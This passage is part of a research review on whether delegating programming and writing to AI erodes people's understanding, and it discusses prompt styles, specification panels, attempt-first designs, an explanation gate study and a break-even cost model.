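People had some idea of what they had lost. In Balepur's experiment, students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores, more than experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth would suggest. The agent's users rated their understanding lower than the chatbot's users did, but still preferred the agent. In Oertel's experiment, 18 of 33 people rated their understanding of generated and handwritten code the same. Ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One said that the tests had passed and the rest was "a problem for my future self".

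Newer systems have overtaken the AI in these experiments. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, Balepur's team used GPT-4.1, and Oertel's team used a model they ran locally. Better AI could make the loss larger or smaller. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to make it larger, because someone who hands over a whole task hardly has to think about what to ask. Oertel's team points out that a stronger model might write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to follow. None of these experiments tested people days later, or had them repair code without AI, as Sankaranarayanan did.

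### What people write of their own accord

Nobody in these experiments had to articulate anything, but people who use AI have to type something, and some put more of their own thinking into it than others. Balepur and colleagues sorted the 152 prompts that students gave the agent into four styles:

| Style | Example | Students who used it | Share of prompts (%) | Average score on own code | Average score on earlier web-programming quiz |
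|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the task's criteria into technical instructions | "Broadcast statusMessage to a p tag under the h1 tag" | 9 | 8.7 | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| Reporting faults for the agent to fix | "Now there is a problem where it only shows player B" | 5 | 4.0 | 0.692 | 0.662 |
| Copying the criteria | "Add a status element in a paragraph tag" | 25 | 79.3 | 0.654 | 0.668 |
| Asking for an explanation of the code | "First, explain the whole project" | 6 | 4.6 | 0.635 | 0.692 |

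This seems to support articulation. Students who wrote a technical instruction had to work out which part of the page should show the game's status and what should go there, and they scored 9 percentage points higher than those who copied the task's wording. In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues similarly found that the more of their prompts people copied from the task description, the longer they later took to find each fault.

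The students who asked for explanations had the highest scores on the earlier quiz and the lowest on their own code. Balepur and colleagues write that the copiers scored lowest on their own code, but their table shows that the students who asked for explanations did. A regression in their appendix that adjusts for the earlier quiz shows the same.

Shen and Tamkin found the opposite. After watching screen recordings, they described six ways in which people had used the assistant:

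| What people did | People | Average quiz score (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86 | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65 | 22 |
| Had the AI do everything | 4 | 39 | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35 | 22 |
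| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24 | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than people who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. If the way people used the assistant caused this difference, people could avoid the loss completely by asking for explanations and thinking about concepts, even when nobody requires them to.

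The two experiments' results may differ because people asked for explanations in different circumstances. The seven who asked only about concepts had to turn the answers into working code, so they used what they had read. A student who opens with "First, explain the whole project" can read the answer and then let the agent do the rest. Qiao's findings fit this account, since students who scored lower on comprehension spent 24 per cent of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8 per cent for higher scorers. The higher scorers wrote something and then went back to inspect the code nearly five times as often as the lower scorers.

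But the groups are too small to support much of this. The 86 per cent at the top of Shen and Tamkin's table is the average for two people. In Balepur's table, the six students who asked for explanations scored 2 percentage points below the copiers, a difference of one or two of their 72 answers. The groups also overlap. Of the agent's 27 users, 25 copied criteria at some point, so at least seven of the nine who wrote technical instructions were also copiers. Technical prompts were so rare that the regression predicts an impossible score of about 110 per cent for an average student who wrote only technical prompts.

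The comparison would be confounded even with thousands of participants, because people chose their own styles. A student can write "Broadcast statusMessage to a p tag" only if she already knows that her code contains something called statusMessage, so her understanding may have led to the prompt rather than resulted from it. Someone who asks for an explanation of the whole project may be asking because she is lost. Adjusting for an earlier quiz of 12 multiple-choice questions cannot rule this out, because the quiz doesn't measure how closely students were following the code or how much they cared about it. Anthropic likewise draws no causal link between how people used the assistant and what they learned.

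The same problem affects evidence about reviewing. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored 0.777 on their own code, while those who accepted them by typing the next prompt scored 0.615. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the earlier quiz (0.714 versus 0.603). Even the file-by-file reviewers scored lower than the average student who used the chatbot.

Shen and Tamkin found one sign that effort alone is not enough for understanding. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz. The memory experiments also suggested this. To find out whether writing technical instructions helps people understand code, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to write them.

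### If the AI can explain the work later

Programmers often call this loss cognitive debt, which is Storey's term. Storey (2026) warns in *Cognitive Debt* that it tends not to show up as failed builds or bugs. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) retells Storey's account of students who, about two months into a project, broke something whenever they tried to make even a simple change. None of them could explain why the product was designed as it was.

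The other name, comprehension debt, means nearly the same thing. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term for understanding that developers knowingly put off. Both names imply that someone will eventually have to make up for the missing understanding, but some programmers dispute this.

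Phoenix (2026), in *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, argues that people should make understanding easy to regain when they need it, because they cannot keep up with agents by trying harder to understand everything. The agent that wrote the code can explain it in minutes, but people must be able to check the explanation against tests, records of how the system runs, and declared types, which are rules about what kind of data each part accepts. Without those checks, Phoenix thinks the agent is just guessing, even if it sounds fluent.

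Some companies already go further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the security company StrongDM builds software under rules that forbid humans to write or review code. Agents work from specifications and test scenarios until the product passes. Less drastically, some developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* have an agent diagnose and repair bugs in code that nobody understands, then run tests to check that everything else still works.

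Others would give up only part of their understanding. Willison (2026) thinks losing track of the code often doesn't matter, for example when it only fetches data from a database and puts it in a standard format. A developer in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) would accept not reading every line as long as people could diagnose and reconstruct the system on demand. The developer still wanted humans to think about the overall design.

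The refund script is close to Willison's example, and it shows that an explanation on demand helps only once someone suspects that something is wrong. On 2 July, the analyst could ask the agent why the report and the payment provider's statement disagree, and it would probably find the cause within a minute. She would not need to be able to repair the script herself. She could have asked on 10 June too, but she had no reason to until the finance manager had another figure to compare.

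The repair also requires a decision that the code cannot settle. If the tables don't record which of three products a customer returned, someone has to decide which category the $60 belongs in. The agent can list the options, but choosing well depends on what finance does with the report. Osmani (2026) argues more generally in *The Intent Debt* that missing goals, constraints and reasons are the one kind of debt agents cannot reduce for people, because often nobody wrote them down. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, agrees that AI can help with explanation, but thinks a team must still recover the intentions and reasons behind its system, which code alone does not contain.

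Another group of replies concerns oversight, and none of them depends on the AI being bad at its job. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone can approve or reject an agent's output without understanding any of it. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) argues that developers need to understand a project well enough to know when to intervene. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* adds that StrongDM's rules upend how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for this.

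A further reply is that AI may misread the code too. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, found that agents were nearly perfect at many artificial programming tasks, even in long programs. They did much worse when they had to compare two large blocks of code, merge what the blocks shared and keep every difference. They relied too much on names and had trouble with single-line differences. Such an agent might also misread a refund script that looks like a correct one. But this reply is weaker because it depends on the failures of AI. Newer models have already replaced the ones tested, so the argument will need constant updating.

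People may also be able to keep some understanding with less effort. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking to a loss of comprehension but suggests that shared team conventions can also help people understand code. If every report in the analyst's company matched refunds to orders in the same way, she could learn that pattern once instead of studying each script.

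The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest about what an overseer must still understand:

| Who | What a person still needs | What people can leave to AI and tests |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Knowledge of the task, enough to specify it | How the code works, spotting errors in it, repairing it |
| Phoenix | How the product works at the level of its main design and the rules it must never break; the general skill to judge these | Details of the code, and most explanation and repair |
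| Willison | How the product works, where the code is not routine | Details of routine code |
| Osmani | The task's goals and reasons; how the system works as a whole | Writing much of the code |
| Storey | The task's goals and reasons; how the product works and how to change it | Some of the work of explaining and keeping track |
| Shen and Tamkin | The ability to spot errors and follow code; general knowledge of the concepts behind it | Remembering exact syntax |

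Almost no one in this debate insists that overseers be able to repair everything without help, even though an agent will not always be available. Everyone leaves people some responsibility for what the product is supposed to do. They disagree most about spotting errors. McCarthy would leave that to scenarios and tests, but these catch only the problems that someone thought to include.

Phoenix's case depends on how quickly and reliably someone who has forgotten the code, or never knew it, can understand it with an agent's help. None of these experiments measured that. The closest evidence comes from Oertel's participants, who looked for faults in unseen code without AI. They spent about four minutes on a single short piece, missed a third of the faults, and were wrong about one in eight of the faults they thought they had found, compared with one in thirty for code they had generated themselves.

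## Experiments that make people specify or attempt the task first

Kewenig and colleagues decided at random who had to give more detail, whereas Balepur's students chose how to word their own prompts. The 297 participants, all knowledge workers in the United States, each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3. One advised a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week, and the other advised a consulting firm's client on launching hybrid work.

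For the first brief, 153 people used the writing tool described earlier, with one panel of editable fields about the goal and another for dividing up the task. The other 144 used the same tool without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief, so any difference there would have to come from something people carried over from the first.

### Better briefs and clearer prompts

An AI model graded all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, including argument, evidence and feasibility. The panel users' first briefs scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, which puts their average brief ahead of about 61 per cent of that group's. On the second brief, which they wrote without the panels, they scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. Both gaps were less than a tenth of a point on the four-point scale.

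The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a trial run, headings had influenced the AI grader's scores, and the panel users' briefs had more of them, so the researchers removed all formatting before the final grading. Human raters, who saw the formatting, also graded 107 of the briefs. They scored the panel users higher by 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second, whereas the AI grader found a gap of about 0.07 for the same briefs, too small to rule out chance. Headings might explain some of the gap the human raters found. But that gap was by far the largest for feasibility, meaning whether a brief set out realistic steps, a timeline and a way to measure success, and headings alone don't provide those.

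So the briefs probably did improve, but as the refund specification showed, a better product is weak evidence that the person who asked for it understands it better. The prompts people typed while writing the second brief are more informative, because by then no one was being asked for goals or parts. The researchers had an AI model score these prompts from 0 to 39 for how clearly they stated the goal and divided up the task. Former panel users averaged 14.4 and the others 11.1. One session with the panels apparently taught some people to say more about what they wanted, at least for the next brief.

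Among former panel users, 36.6 per cent pasted at least half of the assignment's wording into a prompt, as did 43.8 per cent of the comparison group, a difference small enough to be chance. They did this even though everyone knew that the five best briefs on each topic would earn a £20 bonus. The researchers gave all of them a score of zero. Without them, the average scores work out at about 22.8 for former panel users and 19.7 for the comparison group, so most of the gap comes from people who wrote their own prompts.

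People who paste in an assignment don't put any of it into their own words. An employer who used the panels for a week of training and then removed them should expect about a third of the staff to go straight back to forwarding requests unchanged. If specifying a task does preserve understanding, the tool will probably have to keep prompting people to do so.

### Remembering the topic three days later

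Three days after the session, Kewenig and colleagues asked people what each of their briefs had been about:

| | Had used the panels (% correct) | Had not (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| First brief, written with or without the panels | 64.6 | 45.6 |
| Second brief, written without them | 54.4 | 38.0 |

In the right-hand column, more than half of the people who had used AI in the ordinary way could not name the subject of a proposal they had submitted that week. They were doing paid tasks online and had no further use for the briefs, so the analyst would presumably remember her refund report better. Still, remembering the task is the least demanding of the five kinds of understanding.

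The panel users had the advantage that research on generation predicted for people who specify their requests. This advantage is also the most direct evidence that articulating a request preserves any of the requester's understanding, so its weaknesses matter.

Only 159 people answered the recall questions, about half of those invited. The two groups dropped out at nearly the same rate, so dropout is less likely to have created the difference between them. But each group had only about 80 people left, so a gap of 19 percentage points is about 15 people. The researchers estimate that the panels multiplied the odds of naming the first topic by 5.1, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 21. For the second topic, the interval starts at 1.02, where 1 would mean no effect. When the researchers filled in the missing answers using other information about the people who dropped out, the estimates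 for both topics fell to about 3, and both intervals still started just above 1.

The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis before seeing the data. Because both results were so close to the threshold, a different but equally reasonable choice about whom to include or how to mark the answers could have moved either one across it. The marking also allowed for swapped answers, so someone who remembered only the four-day week could get credit for both briefs by writing it twice. Some of the apparent memory of the second brief may therefore be memory of the first.

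Naming a topic also doesn't require knowing anything about the content. Someone can remember writing about a four-day week without knowing whether the brief recommended it. The follow-up survey also asked people to write down everything they remembered about each proposal and to tick the benefits they had discussed, but the paper doesn't report the results. Those results would have shown whether the panels preserved any knowledge of the product as well as of the task.

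It is also unclear how much the panel users articulated, since they could accept the AI's suggestions unchanged. Kewenig and colleagues do not compare recall between users who rewrote the suggestions and users who kept them. If those who rewrote them accounted for most of the benefit, an empty box might work better than the panels. If both groups remembered equally well, putting the goal into words may matter less than having to stop and look at it.

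### What the panels cost

People with the panels spent 27.8 minutes on the first brief, and the others spent 16.4. Those with the panels rated the work more demanding (4.7 against 4.0 out of 10), the AI less helpful (4.4 against 4.8 out of 5) and themselves less in control (3.8 against 4.1). On the second brief, both groups took just under 11 minutes and found the work about equally demanding.

Kewenig and colleagues call this "productive friction" and compare it to desirable difficulties, but the comparison fits only in part. A desirable difficulty makes people think harder about the material, while the panel users' extra effort went mainly into working with the tool. They reported more trouble prompting the AI, managing the tool and keeping track of ideas, and they felt more rushed and stressed. They did not find it reliably harder to think about the topic or develop arguments. A few complained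 about having to specify everything up front. If the extra effort was mostly administrative, a simpler form might keep the benefit and require much less effort.

The panels added 11 minutes, and the experiment had no comparison group that simply waited that long. Adjusting for time spent did not change the gap in quality, but the researchers did not make the same adjustment for recall, and people might well remember a topic better after thinking about it for 28 minutes than for 16. The second brief partly addresses this problem, because both groups spent the same time on it and former panel users still remembered its topic more often. Unless the generous marking produced that result, time alone does not explain it.

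Kewenig and colleagues also tested the two panels together, so we can't tell whether the effect came from stating the goal or from dividing up the task. Participants had the AI throughout, so the second brief shows how well they worked with it after the panels were removed, but little about what they could explain, check or repair by themselves.

### Trying the task before the AI helps

Other researchers have asked people to start the task, which is more demanding than describing it. In the simplest version, the AI is unavailable at first.

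In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people play city council members. A company that had polluted the city's water was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision, using seven documents that included a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and a largely irrelevant interview with the company's founder. Some could use a chatbot loaded with all the documents during the first third of the time, the last third, or throughout. Others had no chatbot.

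The essay scores in the table count valid arguments, references to documents and judgments about their trustworthiness, minus points for mistakes. Afterwards, people summarised as many of the seven documents as they could from memory.

| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 10 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
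| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

Given 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot seem to have written better essays and remembered more. The fairest test of order compares people who had the chatbot for only the first ten minutes with people who had it for only the last ten, because both groups had it for the same amount of time. Those who had it last did better on both measures, but neither difference was statistically reliable. For recall, the only reliable difference was between people who never had the chatbot and people who always had it, which is evidence about the effect of using AI at all, not about when to start. Kewenig and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that starting without AI preserves memory and critical thinking, but these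 comparisons can't support that strong a claim.

The experiment does provide good evidence about how people used extra time. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 raised the essay score by 3.9 points for people who got the chatbot only for the last third of the time, and by 3.0 for people without a chatbot. The gain was only 1.2 points for people who always had the chatbot and 0.7 for those who had it first. Zhi and colleagues then counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not given the writer. With the longer limit, people who started alone made about two more such arguments. People who started with the chatbot made almost no more, even those who lost it after ten minutes and had twenty left. They seem to have treated its answer as a full outline of the problem and stopped looking for other arguments.

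Using the chatbot late also had an advantage over never using it. With 30 minutes, the last-third group gave about as many arguments as people without AI, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the 48 people in that group had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot became available, and then added an average of about two arguments for the offer. One said they had read the documents, made a decision and written the essay before asking the chatbot for pros and cons, which suggests that people can use an AI's answer to test a position they already hold.

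None of this helped people who had only 10 minutes. The last-third group wrote the worst essays, and every group remembered about two documents. A rule that makes people try a task before using AI could therefore lower the quality of work done under a deadline without preserving any understanding. Even with more time, the groups scored about the same when asked whether particular statements about the documents were true.

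### When the benefit appears only later

In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) asked 196 university students to improve a product. One group worked alone, another used ChatGPT however they liked, and a third had to come up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Wong and Qiu then measured what the students could do without AI by having them all invent a product.

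On the first task, the students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative solutions, and those who had to think first did worse. On the second task, the free users did only as well as students who had worked alone throughout, while the students who had thought first did better than both groups. An employer who judged the requirement to think first by the first task alone would have dropped it, and early results in the memory experiments could have misled them in the same way.

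The students who worked alone also had to generate their own ideas but did not get this benefit, so generating ideas was evidently not enough by itself. Wong and Qiu attribute the later gain in originality partly to students working with ChatGPT to improve ideas they already had, whereas students who used it freely mostly told it to produce the solutions. This matches the finding that guessing helps people learn when the right answer follows. In the refund case, it would mean that the analyst should sketch her own method and then have the agent criticise it, and that neither step would help as much alone.

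The result is limited in two ways. The thinking-first group was also told how to use ChatGPT, so the instructions on how to collaborate may have helped as much as the order. And Wong and Qiu's second task tested the general skill of inventing something new, not what students understood about the product they had improved with ChatGPT. Students who used ChatGPT freely did no worse than those who never had AI, so the requirement produced a gain rather than preventing a loss.

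Experiments in other subjects have mostly had similar results. Zhi and colleagues describe one by Kumar and colleagues in which an AI's explanations of maths problems raised students' test scores most when the students had attempted the problems first. In another, by Qin and colleagues, people who used an AI throughout a creative writing task had ideas that were less original than those of people who had it only for the second half.

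*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the largest experiment of this kind, which Bastani and colleagues ran in high-school maths classes. Nearly a thousand students had either an ordinary AI, an AI tutor whose instructions included guardrails to protect learning, or no AI. Access to AI improved students' work while they had it. When it was taken away, those who had used the ordinary version did worse than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did not. The guardrails seem to have prevented a loss, which is closer to what an employer wants from articulation than the gain Wong and Qiu found. But students did not have to write a plan or explain a request to get past the guardrails, so if anything preserved their skill, it was having to do more of the maths themselves.

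Much of the public argument about AI and memory has been about a smaller experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). It recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over three sessions with an AI model, a search engine or no tools. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the AI wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with the AI. The project's website reports higher recall among those who wrote unaided first and used the AI afterwards, and weaker connections between brain regions among those who did the reverse.

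The fourth session can't isolate the effect of attempting a task first, though its result seems to support doing so. The two groups differed both in what they had done for three sessions and in what they were doing when tested, and they had only 18 people between them. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of the results in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Kosmyna also told Scientific American, for *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that people should not overinterpret a short study of a few dozen participants. The recall result is consistent with the larger experiments but adds very little to them.

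Kewenig and colleagues describe a contrary result from an experiment by Lira and colleagues, in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort than people who practised without the tool, but later wrote better letters unaided. They also outperformed people who had received personal feedback from human editors. They learned by reading good work, much as Kalyuga's beginners learned from worked examples. Evidently, people can gain skill from AI-assisted work without attempting the task first, and for beginners, attempting it first may not be the best way to learn.

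### Reasoning before the code appears

Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied something closer to delegated work than these writing and maths experiments did, because their participants received finished code from an AI. They wanted to know whether making students think before they could use the code would help them write similar code alone. They designed seven ways to do this and tested them on 82 students from a data structures course. Each student used one method, or just received the code with an explanation, for four programming tasks. Everyone then wrote two similar programs from scratch without AI.

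In Lead-and-Reveal, the method that did best, the code was hidden and students had to say what the program needed to do next. Each correct answer revealed the next line. Students who used this method averaged 58 per cent on the later programs, compared with 32 per cent for students who had simply received the code. The gap is large, but each group had only ten or eleven students, and after correcting for seven comparisons, the researchers could not rule out chance.

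In this version, students answered by picking from a list, so they recognised the next step without having to phrase it. The researchers then replaced the lists with questions that students had to answer in their own words, with hints and feedback from an AI. This turned Lead-and-Reveal into a real test of articulation before the AI's work appears. A new group of 42 students tried it, and also tried two alternatives on other topics:

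| Method | Score on later tasks without AI (%) | Time on the training task (minutes) | Correlation between confidence and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation shown at once | 57.6 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Lead-and-Reveal, with typed answers | 55.0 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Trace-and-Predict, described below | 64.3 | 21 | 0.15 |

Typing out each step before seeing it took nearly twice as long and brought no gain in what students could do alone. This is stronger evidence against articulation than the small number of students might suggest. All the students tried all three methods, a design that made the benefit of producing something look larger in the memory experiments. The later tasks also closely matched the practice, since students filled in missing lines in code like the code they had just worked through.

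In the method's defense, students used it for only one warm-up exercise and one 15-minute task. The comparison was also demanding, because students who received the code could hover over any line to read an explanation of it. The researchers instead emphasize the last column, which shows that students' confidence in their ability to write such code matched their actual scores somewhat better after Lead-and-Reveal. That would be useful to an employer, since someone who knows she could not repair a script is more likely to ask for help. But a correlation of 0.26 is weak, and the researchers report no test of whether it differs from 0.16.

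The first version of Lead-and-Reveal, which had students choose, looked promising, but the later version, which had them write, made no difference. This doesn't show that choosing works better, because the students, the tests and the comparison method also changed between versions. Requiring students to use their own words had no visible added benefit.

### Predicting what the AI's work will do

None of these experiments tested a prediction requirement, which would make the analyst forecast the refund total before the agent produced it. The closest was Trace-and-Predict, in which students stepped through the AI's code and had to say what value a variable would have next. The tool gave the answer after three tries. This resembles the analyst's forecast about the $60 refund, and it lets students immediately compare their predictions with what the code does, as she would need to.

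In the earlier experiment, students who used Trace-and-Predict scored 54 per cent, against 32 for students who simply received the code. In the later one, they scored 64 per cent, the highest of any group. Neither difference was statistically reliable. The later version also made students explain the purpose of the code after each prediction, so its score can't be credited to prediction alone. It was by far the most laborious method, taking almost three times as long as reading the code and its explanation, and 15 of the 42 students said they would be reluctant to use it for that reason.

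More importantly, the students could see the code when they made their predictions, so predicting what it would do was close to explaining it. The analyst would make her forecast before seeing any code, using what she knows about refunds, and the forecast would be useful because it was independent of the code. Someone who has already written down "$60" will notice when the report shows $180, whereas someone who carefully traces the faulty lookup will correctly predict that it returns three rows for a three-product order and may see nothing wrong.

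### Stating the task or attempting it

Specifying a task and attempting it require different knowledge. To specify the refund report, the analyst has to decide what counts as a refund and who needs the total. To attempt it, she has to work out how to match each refund to a product category, and she will soon run into the order with three products, a problem she could miss even while writing an excellent specification.

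Attempting a task first has stronger support than specifying it for skills that people can use later without AI. Wong and Qiu found a gain on a new task, and Bastani's guarded tutor, which left more of the work to the students, prevented a loss. The main result against attempting first comes from the typed version of Lead-and-Reveal. Kewenig's experiment provides no comparable evidence for specifying because people had the AI throughout. Specifying has stronger support for memory of what the task was. The panels improved recall of the topic, though imprecisely, while Zhi's comparison of early and late access left it uncertain whether starting alone helps people remember their material.

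Specifying a task and attempting it first also suit different people. A finance manager who has never seen a query can say what the report is for, but he can't attempt the query. The analyst could, but whether she should depends on how much of the agent's speed her company will give up. An agent can write a refund script in about a minute, whereas Zhi's last-third group spent two-thirds of their time working without AI.

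As a quicker compromise, she could write two or three sentences on how she would match refunds to categories, then compare them with the agent's plan. She would attempt only the difficult step, and she would get immediate feedback, as Wong and Qiu's students did. Lead-and-Reveal with typed answers was similar, but students answered questions about every step, and afterwards they could do no more on their own than students who had only read the code.

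## Experiments that make people explain the AI's work before using it

An explanation gate lets the AI finish its work at full speed, then withholds the result until the person can explain how it works. In an experiment published in February 2026, Sankaranarayanan tested one on 78 novice programmers in the United States. Fifty-three were undergraduates in computing or a related subject, and 25 had recently finished a coding bootcamp. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the toolkit the task required. They had up to 90 minutes to build a web application in which a student logs in, browses courses, enrols in some and sees a warning if two overlap.

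Sankaranarayanan randomly divided the participants into three groups of 26. The manual group wrote the code by hand, with access to the official documentation. The unrestricted group had an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inside the editor and could insert its code with one click. The gated group had the same AI but could not use its code until they had explained it.

### From insertion to release

The gate was a plug-in that treated any text added at least two lines or 50 characters at a time as AI-written and blocked it. A window then showed the question quoted earlier about causal logic and "state updates". State is the information an application holds at a given moment, such as the courses a student has enrolled in. If someone tried to bypass the window by editing the file directly, the plug-in undid the edit.

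The AI model that graded the explanations was GPT-4o. When an explanation scored below the required 3, the code stayed locked and the participant got two or three guiding questions, which the model had instructions to write without revealing the answer. The participant then tried again. The examples below paraphrase the sample answers in the paper:

| Score | What the explanation does | Example | Result |
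|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates what the user sees | Clicking the button adds the course to the list | Blocked |
| 2 | Names a relevant part but doesn't connect it to the others | The enrolment function sends the course's ID to the database, then the screen changes | Blocked |
| 3 | Gives cause and effect | The app waits for the database to confirm before it updates the list, so the two can't disagree | Released |
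| 4 | Starts to consider what could go wrong | Error handling stops the screen from showing old data if the server fails, but a timeout might be a problem | Released |
| 5 | Covers failures and the wider design | The app shows the course immediately and removes it again if the request fails | Released |

On average, participants reached the gate between six and seven times and needed 2.4 attempts to pass it each time. They submitted 412 explanations at 172 gates in total. Each gate could accept only one, so at least 240 explanations failed. Of the failures, 62 per cent were restatements, which repeated the request or the names in the code without explaining what caused what.

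### Building quickly and repairing alone

For the unaided repair test, Sankaranarayanan planted the fault in the enrolment code. The altered code no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, and no longer removed the course from the screen if saving failed. A student could therefore enrol in a course, see it on the list and find it gone after refreshing the page.

| | Manual | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
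|---|---|---|---|
| Average product score on 12 automated tests (%) | 65.2 | 92.4 | 89.1 |
| Average building time (minutes) | 88.4 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| People who repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate made little difference to the product, and the 3-point gap between the AI groups could easily be chance. The gate added 16.4 minutes, but the gated group still finished about 24 minutes sooner than the manual group. Ten more people in the gated group than in the other AI group could repair their own application. This is the best evidence so far that articulation can preserve the ability to repair delegated work.

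At first, 72 per cent of the gated group found the gate "annoying" or "an obstacle". But 64 per cent of those who repaired the fault said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. One had been about to click "Apply" and move on when the window made them realise they didn't know why the state was updating.

Sankaranarayanan also measures the loss as "epistemic debt", which is a group's average product score minus the percentage of its members who made the repair. It was 69.3 points for the unrestricted group, 27.6 for the gated group and −4.0 for the manual group. This measure is hard to interpret because it subtracts a share of people from the quality of an application. A group that built nothing and could repair nothing would have no debt. The repair counts alone are more informative.

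### What else could explain the repairs

At the gate, everyone was asked about state updates, and the planted fault was in a state update. The sample answer that scores 3 explains why the application waits for the database, and the one that scores 5 explains how it reverses a failed enrolment. Sankaranarayanan later removed those two features. The gated group had therefore practised for this test, much as people who judge rhymes do better on a rhyming test. This may also be why so many of them said the gate showed them where to look.

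A fault in the code that detects overlapping courses would have better tested whether participants understood the rest of the application. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that explaining a piece of code helps people repair that piece soon afterwards. For the refund report, a gate that required the analyst to explain the monthly schedule might not help them repair the lookup.

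The guiding questions may have taught people as much as the explaining did. With at least 240 rejections among 26 people, the average participant received about nine sets of questions. One sample reply points out that the participant has left out the link between the database request and the change on the screen, where the fault would later be. Questions like these may well teach people how their code works, even if their own explanations are poor.

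Feedback can change people's behaviour even when they don't have to write anything. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an AI model summarised how each person had used the assistant on a problem and which parts they had worked through themselves. People only had to confirm that they had reviewed the summary, yet this feedback reduced how much thinking they handed over. Handing over less thinking isn't the same as understanding the work better, but the result shows why a trial of the gate needs a group that gets the guiding questions without having to answer them.

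The gated group also spent longer with the code. Sankaranarayanan estimates that they spent 36 minutes actively thinking, compared with 18.5 for the unrestricted group, but this estimate counts time at the gate as thinking. The experiment had no group that had to wait without writing anything, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the delay.

The 16 and 18 repairs are weak evidence that the gate restored nearly everything that people lose by delegating. The manual group ran out of time with only 42 per cent of the requirements met, whereas both AI groups met all of them, so the manual group had less code to search. It may also have faced a different repair. Sankaranarayanan reports that the AI groups had a working enrolment feature before the fault went in, but does not report the same for the manual group.

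Another difference is that the analyst's script was already wrong when she would have had to explain it, while participants explained code that worked and the fault came later. If explaining helped people catch the AI's mistakes, the gated group should have produced better applications than the unrestricted group, and it didn't. The test scores were already high, which left little room for improvement, but the experiment offers no evidence that a gate would have stopped the refund report going out.

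The repair also came immediately after the building phase. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested memory both immediately and 48 hours later, in 29 people who had programmed with AI and 26 who had not. The AI users remembered less about their code at the end of the session. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the immediate test alone would have been enough to measure it. At the later test, 12 of the AI users could not recall a single line, compared with one person in the other group. But nobody in that study had to explain anything, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of a gate lasts.

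### When sixteen minutes are worth spending

An employer might still want to know whether the gate would be worth its cost if the result held up. Suppose there is a probability *p* that someone will later have to repair the work without AI, and that failing to do so would waste *L* minutes. The gate costs 16.4 minutes every time and raises the chance of a successful repair by 38.4 percentage points. It saves time on average when

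*p* × *L* × 0.384 > 16.4

or when *p* × *L* is more than about 43 minutes.

With only 26 people in each group, the 38.4 points are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 14 to 63 points, which puts the break-even value of *p* × *L* anywhere from about 120 minutes down to 26. The table shows how much time a failed repair would have to waste for the gate to pay off:

| Chance of needing an unaided repair | If the gate adds 63 points | If it adds 38.4 points | If it adds 14 points |
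|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 52 minutes | 1.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 4.3 hours | 7 hours | 20 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 43 hours | 71 hours | 200 hours |

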